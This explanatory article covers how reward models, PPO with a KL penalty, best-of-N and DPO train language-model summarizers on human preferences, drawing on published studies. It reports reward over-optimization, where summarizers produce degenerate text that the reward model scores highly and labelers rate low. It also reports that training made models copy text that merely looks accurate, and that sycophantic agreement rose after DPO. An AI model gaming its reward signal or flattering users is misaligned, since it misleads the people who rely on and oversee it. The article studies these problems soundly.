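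Labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.

Most pairs went to a single labeler, because the researchers wanted as many labels as possible. When two labelers judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of pairs. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Discarding low-confidence labels didn't improve the reward model, and neither did leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the others.

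### The reward model

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned summarizer, with an added layer that outputs a single number. Let *r*(A) be its score for the summary that the labeler chose and *r*(B) its score for the other one, given the same post. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The function σ converts the difference in scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler prefers A. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The loss has the same form as the penalty in supervised fine-tuning, −log *p*, but *p* is now the probability of the labeler's choice instead of a word.

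| Difference in score | Predicted chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.64 | 65% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

In one test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. In a summary about a crush, one labeler changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her", and the reward model's score rose by 0.64. That difference corresponds to a predicted chance of about 65% that a labeler would prefer the edited version. In training, a pair with this difference adds 0.42 to the loss if the labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary and 1.06 if the labeler prefers the other one.

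The reward model also made mistakes. Another summary described a friend who smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. A labeler corrected the ending from the writer losing a good friend to losing a good phone, but the score fell by 0.64.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every summary of a post would not change the loss. The researchers therefore set the average score of the reference summaries to zero.

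The difference between two summaries' scores reflects how consistently labelers prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. Suppose 90% of labelers reject a summary with a clumsy opening, but only 55% reject one with a wrong date, because most don't check it. The reward model fits these choices best when the score differences are 2.2 for the clumsy opening and 0.2 for the wrong date. The summarizer then loses about ten times as much reward for the clumsy opening, even if every labeler would consider the wrong date more serious if they noticed it.

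The trained reward models detected some errors of meaning. About 97% of the time, the larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored a summary above a copy in which the people's roles were swapped. But the models also learned some shortcuts. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers were not asking for advice, the smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the altered summary higher in about two-thirds of cases. This is probably because so many posts in the training data, which was mostly about relationships, asked for advice.

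### Training the summarizer against the score

The summarizer now practices on posts and receives a score for each summary. Ordinary training can't use the score directly, because a summary is a series of separate word choices and the score doesn't vary smoothly with them. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In outline, it works like this:

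1. The summarizer writes summaries for a batch of posts.
2. The reward model scores each finished summary.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect.
4. The algorithm makes the choices that led to better scores than expected more probable and the others less probable, in small steps.

The researchers continued training until the summarizer had written a million summaries. This stage doesn't need reference summaries, so they could use about 288,000 posts, more than twice as many as they had for supervised fine-tuning. But the score covers the whole summary, so it doesn't directly show which word was wrong. If an otherwise excellent summary has one invented date, the algorithm needs many other examples to link the lower score to the date.

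The reward also includes a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the model that training started from. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the summarizer now gives to summary *y*, and *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gave it, the full reward is

*R*(*y*) = *r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

The constant β scales the penalty. If a summary has become 1,000 times as probable, the logarithm is 6.9, and at β = 0.05, the value in OpenAI's main experiments, the penalty is 0.35. The average of this logarithm over the summarizer's own output is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

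Without the penalty, the summarizer might settle on one kind of high-scoring summary and write little else. It might also start writing text unlike anything in the comparisons. The reward model's scores are unreliable on such text, so a summary can score well without being good.

In practice the penalty was fairly light. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer, the KL divergence was 14.0, which means that a typical summary had become about 1.2 million times as probable as it was under the starting model. For a summary of 40 tokens, that is a factor of only 1.4 per token. The penalty averaged 0.7, about as much as the one-word edit to the summary about the crush added to its score. The divergence depends heavily on β. With one earlier reward model, it was 3.8 at β = 0.10, 9.4 at β = 0.07 and 19.0 at β = 0.05.

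Repeating the loop lets the reward model train on comparisons of the kinds of summaries the summarizer has started to write. The researchers sampled from whichever models seemed most useful at the time, without a strict schedule. They trained their first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and their last on about 65,000. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training data, and reinforcement learning for the larger summarizer took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

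### The ideal result

It is possible to work out exactly what summarizer this objective favors. The derivation below follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a single post, training tries to maximize the average reward after the penalty:

Σ *p*(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))]

The sum runs over every possible summary *y*. Now define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each starting probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β) and rescaling:

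*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all summaries, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = β log(*q*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*

Putting this into the average reward cancels *p*₀ and leaves

β log *Z* − β Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

The first term doesn't depend on *p*, so training can't change it. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between *p* and *q*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The average reward is therefore highest when *p* = *q*.

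For any two summaries A and B of the same post, *Z* cancels, and the odds between them are

*q*(A) / *q*(B) = (*p*₀(A) / *p*₀(B)) × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / β)

If β were 1, the ideal summarizer would multiply the starting odds by the labelers' odds. At β = 0.05, dividing by β multiplies the score difference by 20, which raises the labelers' odds to the 20th power. The edit about the crush had a predicted preference of 65%. If the two versions started out equally likely, the ideal summarizer would be about 360,000 times as likely to write the edited one.

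### The wedding-dress comparison

The same arithmetic can turn a narrow majority into near certainty, as a post from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* illustrates. The writer is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law and offend her. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. Seven labelers compared two summaries, paraphrased here:

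- A: She has doubts about whether to try on wedding dresses, and about whether her bridal party can get things done.
- B: She thinks she will end up in tears and offend her mother-in-law.

Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers call A inaccurate, because the writer never explicitly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. They consider B entirely accurate but think it misses the essence of the post. (A strict judge might object to B as well, since it turns a worry into a prediction.)

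Suppose a reward model fitted this split exactly. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers A would be 4/7, so the odds would be 4/3 and the score difference would be log(4/3), or about 0.29. If both summaries started out equally likely, the ideal odds in favor of A would be (4/3) raised to the power 1/β:

| β | Odds of A over B |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.35 (an early OpenAI experiment) | 2.3 to 1 |
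| 0.10 | 18 to 1 |
| 0.05 (the main experiments) | 315 to 1 |

At β = 0.05, the ideal summarizer would write the inaccurate summary about 315 times as often as the accurate one, even though three of the seven labelers preferred the accurate one.

The same calculation would have given odds of 315 to 1 for the accurate summary if one labeler had switched from A to B. Even if labelers in general were evenly divided, a group of seven would split four to three, in one direction or the other, more than half the time, so the direction of this split could be chance.

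A real summarizer also wouldn't end up with these odds. The researchers picked this pair out of ten hard cases to illustrate a tradeoff between accuracy and coverage, so it can't show how often labelers choose the less accurate summary. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, so its scores for these two summaries would depend mostly on what labelers chose for other posts.

The assumption that both summaries start out equally likely is also unrealistic, because longer texts usually have lower probabilities and A is longer than B. In pairs of summaries from OpenAI's smaller supervised model, the longer one was more probable only 29% of the time. If the starting model made B 1,000 times as likely as A, B would still be about three times as likely as A in the ideal result.

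Real training also falls short of the ideal because it runs for a limited time and has to use one set of parameters for every post. However, OpenAI evaluated its models at a temperature of zero, where a model always writes its most probable next token, so even a small lead in probability can decide which summary a reader sees.

### Picking the best of several summaries

A reward model can improve summaries without further training of the summarizer. In best-of-*N* sampling, the summarizer writes *N* summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the reader gets the one with the highest score. OpenAI used this method with *N* between 8 and 512 to produce some of the summaries that labelers compared.

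Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of *N* summaries, as scored by the reward model, can beat a single new one at most *N*/(*N* + 1) of the time. If no two scores are equal, the new summary has a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of being the best of *N* + 1 summaries drawn in the same way. The limit is 89% for eight summaries and 98.5% for 64, so most of the possible gain comes from the first eight. How often people would also prefer the winning summary depends on the reward model.

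Best-of-*N* uses only the order of the scores. If the two wedding-dress summaries were the only ones possible and equally likely, best-of-*N* would return B only when all *N* attempts produced B. With eight attempts, the chance of this is 1 in 256, so the odds in favor of A are 255 to 1. Choosing the best of eight would therefore amplify the four-to-three split nearly as much as ideal training at β = 0.05.

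For ordinary posts, which have many possible summaries, best-of-*N* stays much closer to the starting model than reinforcement learning does. OpenAI calculated the KL divergence for best-of-*N* with the formula log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which gives 1.2 for eight summaries and 5.2 for 512. Reinforcement learning on a model of the same size reached 18.0. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula gives only an upper limit, so the real gap may be wider. The formula is nearly exact when every possible output is improbable, but it can be far too high when there are only a few outputs. In the two-summary case, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many attempts the model makes.

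OpenAI found that labelers judged summaries from best-of-*N* and PPO to be of similar quality when the two methods reached the same average reward. The main drawback of best-of-*N* is that the model must generate *N* summaries for every request. Developers can reduce this work by fine-tuning a model on the winning outputs so that it learns to produce similar ones in a single attempt. According to Beirami and colleagues, Llama 2's training included this step.

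### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes further and trains the summarizer on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the ideal summarizer, which also works in reverse. If a summarizer is ideal for some set of scores, its probabilities reveal the difference in score between any two summaries of the same post:

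*r*(A) − *r*(B) = β log(*q*(A) / *p*₀(A)) − β log(*q*(B) / *p*₀(B))

The term β log *Z* has disappeared because it is the same for both summaries. This is what makes the method practical, since calculating *Z* would mean adding up every possible summary. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the summarizer in training, *p*, in place of the ideal one:

loss = −log σ(β log(*p*(A) / *p*₀(A)) − β log(*p*(B) / *p*₀(B)))

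A is again the preferred summary. A summary's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. Each training step makes A more probable relative to B, and the step is larger when B currently scores higher than A. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

At the start of training, *p* and *p*₀ are the same, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference at β = 0.05 is about 0.07, and the implied chance that a labeler prefers A is only 52%. To reach the 57% of the wedding-dress split, training would have to change the odds by a factor of 315, as before. In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same ideal result if labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there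 is enough data.

If a pair has just one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two summaries grows, so the gap will keep growing until training ends or conflicting labels on similar pairs stop it. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even if the preferred summary becomes less probable, as long as the other summary loses probability faster.

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because the summarizer doesn't have to generate summaries during training and there is no reward model or value function to train. On OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, DPO did at least as well as PPO. But its preference pairs are usually fixed in advance, so if training leads the summarizer to make a new kind of error, no pair will penalize that error. A reward model can at least score the new summaries, and it can also score summaries of posts that no labeler has seen.

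### What developers report using

DPO is now a standard stage in training openly documented models. It is the second of Olmo 3's three stages after pretraining, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same order for Tülu 3, another family of open models.

The pairs used to train these models don't necessarily come from human labelers. Olmo 3's DPO stage used 125,000 pairs chosen by a simple rule, another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The rule comes from delta learning, which pairs a reasonably good answer with a deliberately worse one. According to *Olmo 3*, this training aims to make the model more capable as well as to match people's preferences, and the quality of a pair depends mainly on the contrast between its two answers. The preferred summary in a pair can therefore contain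 an error, as long as the other is clearly worse.

The choice of pairs can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's opinion) more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after DPO. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the delta-learning pairs.

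The French company Mistral uses a version of DPO that brings back the reward model. *Ministral 3* (2026), its report on a family of small models, describes "online" DPO, in which a reward model scores the model's own outputs during training. This avoids the problem of fixed pairs, but the result again depends on the reward model's scores. For the reasoning models, Mistral applies online DPO after reinforcement learning and removes the reasoning from each output so that the reward model scores only the answer.

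The companies that make the most widely used chatbots disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. It also says chats may be used in training if users send feedback on them, for example with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allow it. It doesn't specify the algorithm, who or what judges the pairs, or how many involve summaries.

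In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason before they answer, and that the training data includes material from users and human trainers. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among its improvements to the model's alignment. The grader could be a person, a reward model fitted to human preferences, or an automatic checker like the entailment classifiers some researchers use instead of a reward model.

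## What training on human preferences did to summaries

OpenAI's first attempt to train summarizers on human preferences produced a model that mostly copied its source. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it on about 60,000 human judgments for Reddit posts and did the same for CNN/DailyMail articles. For each judgment, a labeler picked the best of four summaries. The main models had no supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and preference training, and labelers supplied judgments while the training was running.

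### Learning to copy

Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues call this "worrisome", and they found that the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

The preference-trained model was selective about copying the openings of posts. Across all Reddit posts, 28.3% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or something similar. The pretrained model also skipped such openings, so preference training may not be the reason.

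The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model on each collection and counted how many contained only supported statements:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Pretraining, then preference training | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

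(The paper's text puts the copying model's accuracy at 90% and 95%, but these counts work out to 87% and 97%.)

Preference training made the pretrained model far more accurate but made almost no difference to the fine-tuned one, whose change from 8 to 11 out of 30 could easily be chance. The fine-tuned model also copied much less after preference training, only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It mostly paraphrased, often badly, swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to have come from copying.

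Copied summaries look accurate to labelers partly because they usually are. Labelers had instructions to mark down information that did not appear in the text, but no instructions against copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied by chance, and training reinforced copying because those summaries tended to be accurate.

That doesn't explain why labelers so often rejected the human-written references. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it was quick. A labeler can confirm a copied sentence by finding it in the source, but checking a paraphrase requires understanding both texts. The researchers also struggled to catch careless work because they needed the labels quickly. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler did so 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random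 choices.

The model wasn't especially good even at copying. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

### The 2020 results

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI used larger models and fine-tuned them on reference summaries before the preference training. The researchers personally trained the labelers and collected comparisons in batches between rounds of model training, which gave them time to check the labels. They trained only on Reddit posts, because it is hard to write a better summary of a news article than a copy of its opening.

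Labelers compared each model-written summary with the reference for the same post. A model whose summaries were as good as the references would win 50% of the time. The feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

Some of that lead came from length. The summaries could be up to 48 tokens long, and the feedback-trained models learned to use most of that limit because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted a labeler's choice between two summaries based on which systems wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting this logarithm to zero gave the predicted result for summaries of equal length.

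After the correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The correction assumes that extra length helps every system equally, which may not be true. But when the researchers compared summaries of similar length, the feedback-trained model beat the supervised one at every length.

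The third due to length may also reflect a real improvement, since a longer summary can tell the reader more, and someone with room for 48 tokens may want the extra information. The correction shows only that the model did more than write longer summaries.

A more serious limitation is that the two methods did not get equal human effort. Labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries for preference training, while the supervised models learned from TL;DRs that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. In a fair test, labelers would have spent a similar amount of time writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The researchers acknowledge this and say that collecting those summaries would have cost too much. Their results show that preference training beats imitating Reddit users, but not whether it would still win if the supervised model learned from carefully written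 summaries.

### Which failures became rarer

When labelers scored individual summaries, the feedback-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the reference summaries.

The appendix includes five sources with scored summaries, which the researchers present as random examples. The table compares the scores of the two 6.7-billion-parameter models, with the supervised model's score first. Two of the sources are news articles, but both models learned to summarize from Reddit posts.

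| Source | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit: a forgotten work schedule | 5 → 7 | 7 → 6 | 3 → 6 |
| Reddit: a relationship that is hard to read | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 2 → 7 |
| Reddit: a boyfriend who plays too many video games | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 |
| News: pole-dancing robots at a technology event | 6 → 7 | 5 → 7 | 5 → 5 |
| News: a crying toddler taken off a flight | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 5 → 6 |

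The five examples suggest why coverage improved most, though they are too few to establish an average. For the relationship post, the supervised model practically repeated the title, in which an 18-year-old says he doesn't know how to read his relationship with a 17-year-old. That summary is accurate, so its accuracy score could not improve, but it leaves out nearly everything that happened. The feedback-trained model mentioned the three dates, his feeling that she wasn't interested in a conventional relationship, and what he wanted to ask her.

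The supervised model's coherence scores had little room to rise either. All the models in the study did well on coherence, probably because their summaries were so short. A summary of a novel can drop a character partway through or contradict itself, but a 48-token summary is hardly long enough for such errors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether preference training fixes the coherence failures of long summaries.

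The gain in accuracy looks more solid, because this time the larger model did not achieve it by copying more. The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's pairs of neighboring words that appeared in the post in the same order. This share was 46.0% for the larger feedback-trained model and 48.9% for the larger supervised one. The smaller model copied slightly more after preference training (53.3%, up from 49.0%), so copying may explain part of its improvement.

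Feedback-trained models still made factual errors. In the toddler story, the airline defended its decision to remove the family. The smaller feedback-trained model wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", which makes the airline's defense sound like the result of an inquiry. The labeler gave that summary a 4 for accuracy. The larger model correctly attributed the claim to the airline.

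The news results show the effect of preference training on a kind of source that the models had not seen during that training:

| Summary of a CNN/DailyMail article | Average length in characters | Average overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, feedback-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summary | 314 | 5.54 |
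| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback-trained model did nearly as well as the one trained on news, although its summaries were only a little over half as long. This is good evidence that it learned something general about summaries rather than just the tastes of people who read relationship posts. But the article's first three sentences beat every model in this table, even though OpenAI had trained these labelers carefully, so the preference for copying in 2019 can't have been entirely due to haste.

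### What the reward model could detect

The tests with swapped roles and an added "What should I do?" were part of a longer series. Each test used pairs of summaries in which the researchers considered one better, and they counted how often the reward model scored that summary higher. Random guessing would pick that summary 50% of the time.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
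| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original summary | The same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| The post's title | The title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences, in order | The same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
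| The post's title | The title, twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

Both reward models were good at detecting contradictions, at least when a summary confused who did what to whom. They also easily detected a title from a different post.

The reward models were less reliable at detecting additions. Even the larger one scored the version with the added question higher about a quarter of the time. This test is the closest in the table to an extrinsic hallucination, though a stock question is easier to spot than an invented age or date. A reward model that misses one addition in four only weakly trains the summarizer to avoid them.

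The results for shuffled sentences are harder to interpret as a measure of how well the models judge coherence. The larger model preferred the shuffled version about a quarter of the time, but three sentences picked at random from a post may not make sense in any order, and the researchers do not report how often people preferred the original order.

The repeated title is a clearer failure. The larger reward model gave the doubled title a higher score about 42% of the time, although the repetition adds nothing. It did much worse than the smaller model here, so a bigger reward model is not better in every respect. A bias toward length may be the reason. When labelers improved summaries by lengthening them, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time, about as often as people did (88.6%). When the improvement made the summary shorter, it preferred the edit only 66.0%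 of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. (These figures come from the appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones.)

The simplest way to correct a hallucination is to delete the unsupported detail, which shortens the summary. A reward model that undervalues shorter summaries will therefore undervalue some of those corrections. The summarizer may then earn a higher reward by replacing the invented detail with something true, or by leaving it in.

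The reward model's scores also stopped reflecting coherence when the summarizer moved too far from its starting model. In a separate experiment with an earlier reward model, the researchers weakened the KL penalty until the divergence from the starting model reached about 250, compared with 14 for the final model. The summaries became long, rude and full of odd spellings. Two summaries of unrelated posts, one about taking up gymnastics and the other about an idle colleague, both included the phrase "stubbornly postponees". They still gave a rough idea of each post, and the reward model scored them highly, but labelers did not. Labelers' ratings had risen with the reward model's scores under light training, but they fell with further training, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

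Further improvement also becomes harder because labelers agree less about good summaries than bad ones. They agreed 70.8% of the time when comparing two summaries from the larger supervised model, but 60.4% of the time (with a margin of error of about six points) when comparing two from the larger feedback-trained model. The remaining errors are presumably ones that labelers overlook or weigh differently, so another batch of comparisons would give the reward model less information about them.

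### Hallucination in InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers to a wide range of requests, then used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on those answers. Labelers then ranked four to nine outputs for each request, which gave between 6 and 36 preference pairs per request. The rest of the training mostly followed the 2020 method.

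Labelers checked for made-up information in outputs on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. They found hallucinations in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT had received both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while GPT-3 had received neither, so the difference can't be attributed to preference training alone.

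The fairer comparison is with a model that had received only the supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues trained such models, but the two headline figures do not include them. The fine-tuning examples alone may have taught the model to stick to the supplied text. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore account for the whole drop in hallucination from 41% to 21%, or it could have pushed the rate below 21% before preference training raised it again.

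The figures are also weaker evidence about summaries than they seem. They cover questions about a supplied text as well as summaries, and the researchers pooled models of different sizes because they had too little data to separate them. Only 4.2% of the requests used to train the reward model were for summaries. Both figures describe models from 2022, so they can't show what preference training would do to a current model.

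Ouyang and colleagues also changed the labelers' instructions between training and testing. During training, they told labelers to put helpfulness first when an answer could not be both helpful and truthful. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. A reward model trained under the earlier instructions could learn to favor a helpful answer with an invented detail over a faithful but more limited one.

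There is better evidence that the whole procedure made the model follow requests more closely. InstructGPT obeyed explicit limits, such as a request for no more than two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and it ignored the task less often. This is relevant to summaries that are the wrong length or don't serve their purpose. Like the hallucination figures, though, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because learning from example answers would also teach a model to do what it was asked.

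Preference training also lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests that ask questions about a passage. The model may have become worse at using a source even as its answers became more pleasing, though some of the drop could come from a change in how it phrased its answers. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and labelers liked the model no less.

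### Human and AI feedback on the same summaries

Developers now take many preference pairs from AI judges, so it matters whether training on AI preferences produces different summaries from training on human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback versus human feedback), using OpenAI's Reddit data. They trained one reward model on the human labelers' original choices and another on a larger language model's choices about the same data. They then used each reward model to train a copy of a small summarizer that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

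The AI judge, PaLM 2 Large, read a post and two summaries and wrote an assessment of their coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It then gave a probability that each summary was better. Language models can favor whichever option comes first, so the researchers repeated each comparison with the order reversed and averaged the results. On pairs where the human labelers had been confident, the judge agreed with them 78% of the time.

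Human feedback and AI feedback improved the summaries by about the same amount. Human evaluators preferred the human-feedback model to the supervised one 73% of the time and the AI-feedback model to the supervised one 71% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When evaluators compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they preferred each half the time. Both models wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, but they still outperformed it after a correction for length.

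Lee and colleagues then read the summaries and noticed that the two models sometimes failed in different ways. The human-feedback model sometimes invented plausible details where the AI-feedback model did not. For example, one human-feedback summary gave the writer's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. The AI-feedback model was sometimes less fluent and wrote run-on sentences. It also ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the writer had not asked that. AI feedback therefore did not prevent all unsupported additions, and this one resembles the unsupported "What should I do?" that OpenAI's reward models sometimes failed to penalize.

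The evidence for this difference is thin. When evaluators ranked both models' summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which model wrote each one, the differences were not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the reason could be that people notice clumsy sentences more readily than small made-up details, while a language model checks details more thoroughly but penalizes awkward prose less.

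A test of only 70 posts could easily miss a real difference. If every post produced a winner, one model would have to win about 44 of them for the result to reach the usual threshold for significance. For accuracy, many posts probably produced no clear winner because neither summary contained invented details, which would leave even fewer posts that could show a difference.

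## Where human preferences and accuracy part

The age that one of Lee and colleagues' human-feedback summaries invented may have been a one-off. But there is a general argument for expecting such details to survive training on human preferences:

1. Checking a claim against its source takes effort.
2. Labelers therefore judge partly by what they can see quickly, such as length, fluency and confidence.
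3. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score summaries the same way.
4. Training the summarizer against that score exaggerates the tendency, so summaries come to look more accurate than they are.

Researchers have tested every step, though often on tasks other than summarization.

### The cost of checking

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited people online to look for errors in language models' news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. Participants saw two outputs at a time and marked each for ten kinds of error, two of which concern accuracy. Factual errors are claims that are false regardless of what the request said. Inconsistency means misrepresenting material in the request, which makes a summary unfaithful.

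Participants agreed with each other much more about refusals than about facts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.94 on whether the model had refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether the output contained a factual error. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals because checking facts takes work. Participants were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence per pair and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. In that time they had to read an article and two summaries and check both summaries for ten kinds of error.

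Giving labelers more time may not be enough for them to catch errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which labelers had no time limit. Each summary covered one aspect, such as a story's setting, of a passage a few thousand tokens long. Some labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Others listed every fault they could find, and they caught the planted flaw 27% of the time.

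That figure doesn't apply to ordinary errors, since the writers were trying to hide these flaws. Labelers were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Still, they missed most of the flaws even though nobody was rushing them.

The effort needed to check a summary depends heavily on the source. OpenAI's 2020 labelers compared summaries of at most 48 tokens with Reddit posts of at most 512. A careful person can do that in a few minutes, so the argument should apply less to that project than to summaries of long reports or books.

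### What lowers a rating

In Hosking and colleagues' first study, a separate group rated the overall quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it far less.

This doesn't prove that the raters neglected accuracy. A refusal leaves the reader with nothing, while a summary with one wrong detail can still be useful, so it may be reasonable to penalize the error less. The regression also relied on errors that other participants had noticed. If they missed many, some outputs counted as accurate contained errors, and the regression would underestimate how much the raters penalized errors.

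When people checked for errors before rating overall quality, their ratings tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't checked. The two groups also ranked the top two models differently. People who hadn't checked rated Falcon 40B at 3.79 and MPT 30B at 3.76, while people who had checked rated Falcon at 3.66 and MPT at 3.77. Participants had marked 8.1% of Falcon's outputs as inconsistent, compared with 3.1% of MPT's.

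These gaps are small, and Falcon also refused and went off topic more often, so inconsistency can't be the only cause. But the result suggests that having labelers look for errors before they choose would be an easy improvement.

To test for inattention, the study also included pairs in which the model had written one of the outputs for a different request. Participants rated that output below the other more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. However, they also marked these outputs as having more factual errors and more internal contradictions, although neither depends on the request. A bad first impression apparently made people see errors that weren't there, and a good one could make them overlook real errors.

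### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested this in a second study, with 1,500 outputs. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond in either a cautious, uncertain way or an authoritative, persuasive one. They used other hidden instructions to request simple or complex language. Participants marked errors as before, and the three authors also labeled 300 outputs themselves to get closer to the true error rate. The table excludes refusals.

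| Instruction about tone | Inconsistent, according to participants | Inconsistent, according to the authors | Factual error, according to participants | Factual error, according to the authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
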